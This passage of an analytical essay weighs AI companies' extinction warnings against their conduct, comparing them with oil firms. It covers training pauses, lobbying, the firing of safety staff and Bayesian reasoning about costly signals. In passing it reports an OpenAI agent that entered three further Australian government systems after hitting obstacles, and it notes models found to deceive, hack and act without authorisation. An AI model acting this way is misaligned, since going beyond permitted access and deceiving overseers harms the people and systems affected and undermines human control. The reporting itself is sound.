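According to Amodei, no incident caused Anthropic's delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he announced it on 30 November, saying Anthropic would require more evidence of safety and alignment before training its next generation of models. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety, compliance and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

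Anthropic could afford the delay, having raised $81.3 billion in its share offering 11 days earlier, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model before using it to research more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which suggests that he doesn't think Anthropic can wait the full period unless its rivals do too.

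Six weeks is also short compared with the company's plans. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Much of that will serve customers and some will pay for safety research, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum against Amodei's warnings. Still, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet these commitments, and it tells investors in its prospectus that its success depends on having the most capable models.

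Neither company has stopped releasing models altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on *Axios* interviews with more than two dozen people, says some unreleased models have become harder to control and may never be released. Staff had discussed keeping future models inside the laboratories or no longer training stronger ones, but had not decided to do either for the next generation. Anthropic pointed out that a model kept inside a company can still be dangerous. It had also suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

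### Promises to slow down together

OpenAI next proposed a limit that all developers would share. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Altman and Brockman followed with a plan for a series of thresholds, each of which a company could cross only after proving that its safeguards were good enough.

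The plan needs a measure of how capable a model is, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic version of the measure, tested on the company's own code, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they would be.

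A limit based on these numbers would be hard to enforce. Each laboratory tests its models on different data, so the scores aren't comparable, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants to combine several measures. OpenAI's plan also leaves out what governments would do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As of early December, the plan was a proposal to rivals, and OpenAI had not promised to stop at any particular level if they didn't.

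Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, said she and 1,385 others had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of everyone who works at a frontier laboratory. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the request more cautiously, as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. The signatures show that concern about AI development extends well beyond a few chief executives. But a company that endorses such an appeal gives up nothing until a government acts, so its response to actual bills is more informative.

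### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic adopted a stricter rule in 2023. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place, regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it both had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It replaced the firm commitment with a published list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models pose.

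The company said that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had done little. Its researchers had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because test results were often unclear.

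These are serious reasons, and the first follows from the logic of a race. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company. The new policy releases Anthropic from its commitment in a close race, which is when people would most want it to hold. Some European oil producers similarly retreated from their plans to cut production.

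In October 2026 Zvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone. A month later it did slow down alone, for at least six weeks. Anthropic may therefore be somewhat more cautious than its policy requires. But because the delay was voluntary, outsiders could not have enforced it and would have no basis to object if Anthropic decides in January that six weeks were enough.

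### Bills the companies opposed and supported

Obsolete called California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, the first real attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on frontier AI developers. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer that neglected these duties if a catastrophe followed. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

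OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour, including some from companies that were lobbying against it.

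That September, Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. Obsolete says that few of the companies' arguments hold up under scrutiny and that Newsom gave in to pressure. That is a little harsh, because a sincere supporter of regulation could prefer one national law to 50 state ones.

OpenAI said it opposed the state law because the rules should be federal, but its later conduct makes this defence less convincing. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman argued in Congress against a federal approval requirement, although he had proposed federal licences in 2023.

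Anthropic's record is better, but not entirely consistent. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal bill Anthropic had been promoting, and one of the company's top lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. In his November essay Amodei said federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", as UA.News reports, so that states could be stricter. He also said a company that obeyed the rules should still be liable for harm. If Congress passed what he describes, a regulator could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. That is a bigger risk than ExxonMobil took when it backed a carbon tax that had little chance of becoming law.

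### Money for elections

People in the AI industry also fund campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, opposes strict state laws and wants a single national framework. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. One of its earliest targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety.

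Meta set up its own committees to support candidates friendly to the industry, and had committed about $65 million by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

Based on these early figures, opponents of strict state regulation had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave to the other side. The sums are also large compared with API's 1998 plan to oppose climate policy, which had a budget of about $6 million plus advertising. This comparison somewhat understates the oil industry's efforts, because dollars were worth more then and the industry had many other ways to influence Congress.

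Most of this money does not pay for a campaign to cast doubt on AI's risks. A group can oppose a state law without claiming that AI is harmless, and Brockman can warn about losing control of AI and prefer federal rules without contradicting himself. But voters rarely see that distinction in election advertisements. If his donations help defeat the legislators most willing to regulate AI, they reduce the chance of binding rules that could end the race, even if he says common standards are needed.

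### Unwelcome research and late disclosure

Reports that AI companies have held back inconvenient findings mostly concern subjects other than extinction. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that the economist Tom Cunningham had left partly because he felt his team was turning into an advocacy group. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. Earlier that year, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was vetting papers more strictly, and that staff found it harder to publish work that made Google's models look worse than competitors'.

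If the accounts are accurate, these companies talk more freely about a disaster that might happen than about harm that might already be affecting their customers or sales. Exxon did almost the opposite in the early 1980s, when it let its scientists publish on the central danger of its product. But the evidence is what a few current and former employees told reporters, and companies may reject a paper for ordinary reasons, such as that it is weak or would help a rival.

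An incident in Australia gives clearer grounds for criticising OpenAI. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents, assigned to research government spending on healthcare, entered a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also gained access to three other government systems after running into obstacles. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics, separate from individual patients' records, and that Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the breach.

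How serious the delay was depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. It began a wide review of its agents' activity only after the attack on Hugging Face in July. If it discovered the breach during that review, it knew for only weeks before telling Australia. The earlier delay would then be a failure of monitoring, which OpenAI has admitted was incomplete, and that is a different fault from concealment. If OpenAI knew in June, its silence would look much more like the oil companies' silence about their climate research.

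By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. OpenAI has disclosed a great deal since the summer, but much of it came after an attack that Hugging Face could see for itself.

### How companies treat staff who speak out

In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

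Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. He also said OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from it. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. That July, it said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

A few weeks after the *Vox* report, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of AI's dangers involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to support open criticism, not to enforce agreements against it, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish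 anyone who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Six signatories, four current and two former OpenAI employees, withheld their names.

OpenAI revived the argument in the autumn of 2026 when it dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed safety programmes. All three had recently criticised the industry or OpenAI in public. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say it.

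OpenAI said the safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. Three of them said they were given other reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruitment and that she had asked for that access to be removed. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

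OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns and says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It accepted the recommendations in the three employees' joint letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and attributes this to OpenAI's track record.

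OpenAI may have had good grounds, since even an admirable safety researcher can break a reasonable rule about confidential data. But it has not said publicly what the three did, so its remaining staff cannot tell what is allowed. Some will presumably say less to METR as a result, and embedded evaluators learn much of what they need from employees who feel free to talk. Anthropic looks better here so far, because Hubinger and Marks publicly supported Coxon's warning in September while they still worked for the company he had just left.

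### The comparison with oil

The evidence about the two industries is uneven. Historians have read decades of oil company memos that journalists, archives and courts obtained, but most information about AI companies comes from the companies, their employees or leaks.

The fullest record of OpenAI's private discussions so far comes from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He was already warning of the danger in public, and his private reason for building AI was much the same as the one AI leaders give today. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, also raised concerns about concentrated power in private, writing to Musk that they feared he might gain absolute control over the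 technology.

These emails weigh against the strong version of the hype explanation, at least for OpenAI's founders in its early years. They also include a less flattering exchange from 2016, in which Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. But the two sides in a dispute over who controls OpenAI selected these exhibits to support their cases. Nobody has yet published an equivalent of Cohen's 1982 letter in which a researcher at a frontier AI developer tells head office plainly what the evidence implies, along with head office's reply.

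| | Oil companies | AI companies | Where the evidence is one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Exxon's scientists forecast warming about as well as anyone and told managers | Developers find deception, hacking and unauthorised actions in their own models | Oil: extensive internal records. AI: mostly what companies release, plus reviews by METR and Redwood |
| Publication | Exxon published its climate models in technical journals | System cards and incident reports, sometimes late; staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe pressure over unwelcome papers | Nobody outside knows how much AI companies leave unpublished |
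| Public message | Doubt about the science, later replaced by talk of risk and solutions | Warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI; reassurance from Meta | Both are public, but AI leaders' private views rest on testimony and a few old emails |
| Lobbying | Opposed limits on emissions through API, the GCC and funded groups | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047; Anthropic and Musk gave it support; political money mostly favours lighter state rules | Oil: internal strategy papers. AI: public letters and donations, with one leaked draft bill |
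| Staff who speak out | Exxon let its scientists publish; Weissman says he told the company its algae claims were false | OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements until 2024 and fired three safety employees in 2026; Anthropic staff have warned openly | OpenAI has not released its evidence against the three, and its critics have only their own accounts |

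## How much weight a warning from an interested party deserves

Much of what outsiders know about danger inside AI companies comes from people who stand to gain or lose by what they say. They shouldn't be ignored for that reason, since Exxon's scientists also worked for a company with an interest in what they found. But a listener has to ask what they would have said if there were no danger.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

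A car dealer who calls his most expensive model the safest tells a customer very little, because he would say so whether or not it was true. If he makes a statement against interest, such as telling her that a rival's cheaper car is safer, she should pay attention, because he loses a sale if she believes him.

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without losing anything or committing to anything. A waiter's recommendation of today's fish is weak evidence that the fish is good, because he would probably recommend it either way. Cheap talk can still be useful when the speaker wants what the listener wants. If a friend who ate at the restaurant last night warns a diner about the fish, he should believe her, because she has no reason to mislead him.

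A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a speaker who did not believe what he was saying. For example, someone selling a used car can offer to pay for any repairs for three years. He would expect to lose money on that offer if he knew the engine was failing, so the buyer can infer that he thinks it is sound. Expense alone does not support that inference, because the seller could spend the same amount on advertisements just as easily if the car were bad.

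An AI company that warns of extinction and asks for a law loses money only if legislators believe it and act, so its warning is at best a statement against interest. Pausing training delays the company's work whether or not anybody believes its reasons. A researcher who resigns and forfeits shares also takes an immediate loss.

### What a statement should do to a listener's belief

People can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far a statement should change their minds. They need to know how likely they thought the danger was beforehand (the prior), and how likely the speaker was to make the statement if the danger is serious and if it is not:

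new belief = (prior × chance if serious) ÷ [(prior × chance if serious) + ((1 − prior) × chance if not serious)]

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's product is seriously dangerous. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

| What the listener learns of | Chance if the danger is serious | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
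|---|---|---|---|
| Public reassurance from the company | 0.9 | 1.0 | about 18% |
| A private memo in which staff admit the danger | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% |
| A public alarm that also pays | 0.6 | 0.4 | about 27% |
| A public alarm that is costly | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |

For the memo, the calculation is (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.05)] = 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 80 per cent.

The weight a warning deserves depends only on how many times more likely the company is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Most companies would rather not give a costly warning even when the danger is serious, but a company with a safe product would hardly ever give one, so a costly warning is six times as likely if the danger is real. A profitable warning is common in both cases and only one and a half times as likely if the danger is real.

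A company's reassurance is weak evidence because the company would offer it almost regardless of whether it was true. A private memo warning managers that their main product is dangerous is strong evidence because an employee rarely benefits from telling them so. Roger Cohen's 1982 letter to Exxon's head office is an example.

With the same numbers, a listener who hears no costly alarm should lower his belief only from 20 per cent to about 16, because most companies would stay quiet either way. This bears on Karpf's (2026) remark, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei is very worried about AI and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. The example supports Karpf's conclusion well that the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself. But it would be poor evidence that Amodei is pretending to be worried,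 because a sincere believer in the race would also want the money.

The dispute over AI companies' warnings is largely about whether raising alarm helps or hurts the companies. A listener should put the probability that a warning is true at about 27 per cent if alarm brings in customers, investors or favourable rules, and at 60 per cent if it hurts the companies.

Amodei's statements can be used to support both sides. In November he wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, which would mean that its warnings hurt its business. But in his September essay he said that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic gives up very little by asking for one.

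### The hype explanation

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to look as though they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. Such a product would also seem capable of routine work like answering emails. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and does not accuse anyone of lying, but he regards the warnings of Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

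Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called the one-sentence statement on extinction a kind of reverse marketing campaign the day after it appeared, although he too thought the danger was very real. He added that comparing AI to pandemics makes it look like something that arises in nature, when the companies that signed the statement choose to build it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was harsher, saying in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* that the statement looked like "a media stunt" that made the technology seem far more capable than it was.

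Anthropic's share price, which a sceptic might also cite, doesn't show whether investors saw the delay in training its latest model as a cost or a benefit. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day the company announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is scornful of the delay, points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Part of the news was also old, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed the training by more than a month. The post nevertheless concludes that the market did not treat the delay as a cost, but the forced buying could have hidden a loss as easily as it exaggerated a gain.

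Anthropic's prospectus is a poor test too, because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. An employee who warns his managers of "existential risk" gets no such protection and may be taking a personal risk.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply to the hype explanation. He calls the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". Some of his best evidence is how early Amodei was discussing the risks. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, debated how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. The record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee on a safety team of two, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which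 companies would neglect safety.

That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that AI laboratories could form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection of a colleague. Hedley's proposal is close to what Amodei asked for in 2026.

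Amodei feared AI when he had nothing to sell, so he did not invent the fear to sell AI. This is a convincing reply to the claim that he doesn't believe his own warnings. It doesn't answer Serazio, because a sincere, long-held belief can still be good for business. It also doesn't make Amodei an independent witness, because people who expect AI to be immensely powerful are more likely to start AI companies.

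Alexander's second reply deals with that problem better. If profit were causing the alarm, people who don't share in the profits should be less worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, turned to activism in 2023 without having worked for a major AI company. Academics do benefit when their field seems important, but a professor seeking grants has much less at stake than a founder who owns shares.

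Staff who leave have often risked or given up money to speak. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise silence, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. The claim that the alarm is only marketing doesn't explain these choices well. But the choices are evidence only of what the two men believe, and both formed their beliefs among the colleagues who stayed.

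Obsolete argues instead from the behaviour of larger firms. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. If talk of extinction served their interests, their leaders should have been spreading it, but Musk was the only one who said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. This is a good answer to the claim that the technology industry as a whole made the danger up.

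It is less effective against the suspicion that particular companies benefit. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slowdown would hurt it. Meta built its AI strategy around models that anyone could download, and restrictions on those would have hurt Meta and helped companies that keep their models to themselves. A commenter on the Obsolete article made a similar point, quoting a paper on the politics of open AI which argued that OpenAI gains from claims that powerful models are too dangerous to release openly. The dismissive executives are interested parties too, and in the illustrative calculation their reassurance would lower a listener's estimate from 20 per cent to 18.

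### Regulatory capture

Warnings could also help a company shape regulation to serve itself, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals, which is known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires him. Sacks agrees that it is legitimate to worry about AI growing beyond human control, but thinks Anthropic has exaggerated the danger far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he called the kind of regulator Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval.

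The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains that expensive rules would benefit established companies, because they can afford to comply and new companies cannot. For example, an audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The article also argues that open-source models, which anyone may use and modify, could be the most serious long-term competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. It concedes that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, which would not weaken its argument.

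After Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Capture also answers his question, because a company may be happy with a rule that hurts it a little and its competitors a lot. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds to Trump by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under.

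Amodei's plan for companies to agree on limits to their progress is more open to this charge than his plan for audits. Rivals who agree to hold back their products usually break competition law, and he wants an exemption. *'I told you so' will be too late*, a *Financial Times* column carried by The Irish Times, lists several motives a cynic might suspect, including a wish to create a cosy cartel and a wish to slow a hugely costly race. The second motive complicates the lesson of the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies that see no danger but are tired of outspending each other could have the same payoffs as two frightened ones, and would also welcome a rule that slowed them both. A company's request for such a rule therefore shows that it would prefer a slower race, but not whether fear of the technology is the reason.

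The details of a rule reveal more about a company's motives than its request for one. California's SB 1047 would have spared most small firms, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the leading companies as a group were warning about AI in order to be regulated. Anthropic is a more difficult case because it does ask for rules. A company interested only in protecting its position would be unlikely to support remaining liable for harm even after obeying the rules, as Amodei proposes. But it might well support an agreed limit on progress while it was in the lead.

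Proof that Amodei is sincere would not settle how much weight his warning deserves. An honest executive can propose a rule that favours his own company, and he will probably see its merits more easily than a competitor would. Such a rule can still be worth having. The *Financial Times* columnist considers the cynics' questions reasonable but supports a slowdown anyway, because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. The columnist notes that governments rightly regulate other industries that could do enormous damage, such as banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy.

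### The distraction argument

Some critics object mainly that warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's current problems. In 2023 Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Vice that the warnings let companies such as OpenAI divert attention from the false information their systems produce, the legality of those systems and whether people had consented to the use of their data. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Jack Stilgoe of University College London argues that people who build regulation around "a future fantasy" overlook who holds power now and give up on governing the technology that already exists.

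This complaint is partly about money and careers. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a quarrel between researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, and researchers who worry about losing control of future systems. The first group says the second has "hijacked" the conversation, attracting funding, students and sympathetic officials, and that this even helps the companies recruit. Bristow and colleagues consider the two camps caricatures because their members overlap and support many of the same policies.

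In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the distraction argument more rigorously than most of the people who make it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so they are not neutral either. They set out the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if such talk has those effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

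The philosophers ask of each effect whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually minimised the risks. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, and signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems. Google searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it have held steady or grown.

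They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

This is a good reply to the claim that talk of extinction has driven present harms off the agenda. It cannot rule out that those harms would have received more attention without the warnings, because nobody can observe the same years without them. Much of the evidence also comes from 2023 and 2024, when extinction took up far less of the news than it did in the autumn of 2026. Whether a warning distracts from other harms also has no bearing on whether it is true.

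### Sincere and possibly wrong

Amodei's early record, the survey and the resignations make it hard to argue that the people who warn about AI are pretending, but they don't establish that the warnings are right. Prospect complains that journalists have hardly looked into that question because they assume the people who make the technology must know best. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Both sides could be sincere, so sincerity is no guide to which is right.

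Honesty removes one reason to doubt a warning, but an honest speaker with poor judgement can be no more informative than a self-interested one. Suppose a researcher always says what she believes and gains nothing by it, but her judgement is only a little better than chance. She concludes that the danger is serious 60 per cent of the time when it is, and 40 per cent of the time when it is not. These rates are the same as in the example of a public alarm that benefits the speaker, so the listener's estimate of the probability of serious danger again rises from 20 per cent to about 27.

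The skill scores of their projections show that Exxon's scientists knew something about how the climate would change. AI leaders have no comparable record. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade, Kokotajlo at about 80 per cent, and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a research non-profit, has spoken of a 50 per cent chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. These estimates, like the 1,580 collected in a survey, are judgements about events that have never happened, not measurements.

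The field's older forecasts give little reason for confidence. According to Prospect, some of AI's pioneers in the 1950s expected machines to have human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. Today's researchers can at least study capable machines, which nobody had built when the pioneers made their guesses. But studying a system that sometimes deceives its makers does not show how likely a later one is to kill them.

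Waiting will do little to show whether warnings of human extinction are accurate, because survival is only weak evidence against them and nobody would be alive to learn from extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at zero, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50 per cent to about 47, because that forecaster had given survival a 90 per cent chance and the second had called it certain.

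People can learn more from forecasts of smaller events. Amodei's fear in 2017 that companies would race each other has largely come true, though he has since led one of those companies. Outsiders can more easily judge his more recent prediction, about swarms of agents and the internet, if he says in advance what evidence would show he was wrong.

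## How the public and politicians have received the warnings

### Speakers who argue against expectation

Bayes' rule describes how far a warning should change a careful listener's mind. Psychologists have usually found that real listeners give extra credit to someone who argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that he was very persuasive, presumably because a criminal has nothing to gain from better policing.

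Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published a more elaborate experiment in 1978, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main company was polluting a river. The company could make major changes to its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk permanently ruining the river. The researchers wrote the description so that participants would start out neutral. Participants then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who favored protecting the river.

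The lawyer always argued for the environment, but the researchers varied what participants knew about him. He had worked with either industrial or environmental interests, and he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. He was more persuasive when his position went against his background or his audience. When it matched his background, participants thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the issue, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere, which was called a reporting bias.

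AI leaders face suspicions of both reporting bias and knowledge bias. Someone might think Dario Amodei talks about extinction to impress investors (a reporting bias), or that he has spent too long among people who expect superintelligence (a knowledge bias).

The effect is not completely reliable. Wood lists many studies in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and persuaded more people, but also a few in which they did not. In one from 1968, a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one the audience knew nothing about. Wood also predicted that a speaker would get no extra credit for a position very far from the listener's own, because the listener would rather look for another explanation than accept that it might be true. If she was right, warnings of human extinction may benefit less from the effect than most claims.

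These experiments were also simpler than the dispute about AI, because the researchers told participants where the speaker's interests lay, whereas people disagree about where AI companies' interests lie. Someone who believes that alarm costs Anthropic money would see Amodei as similar to the industry lawyer who defends the river, while someone who believes that it attracts customers would see him as similar to the environmentalist.

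### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

A warning of extinction might also make people care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

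They divided participants into four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons. By convention, a figure below 0.05 counts as good evidence of a real effect.

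| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
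| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

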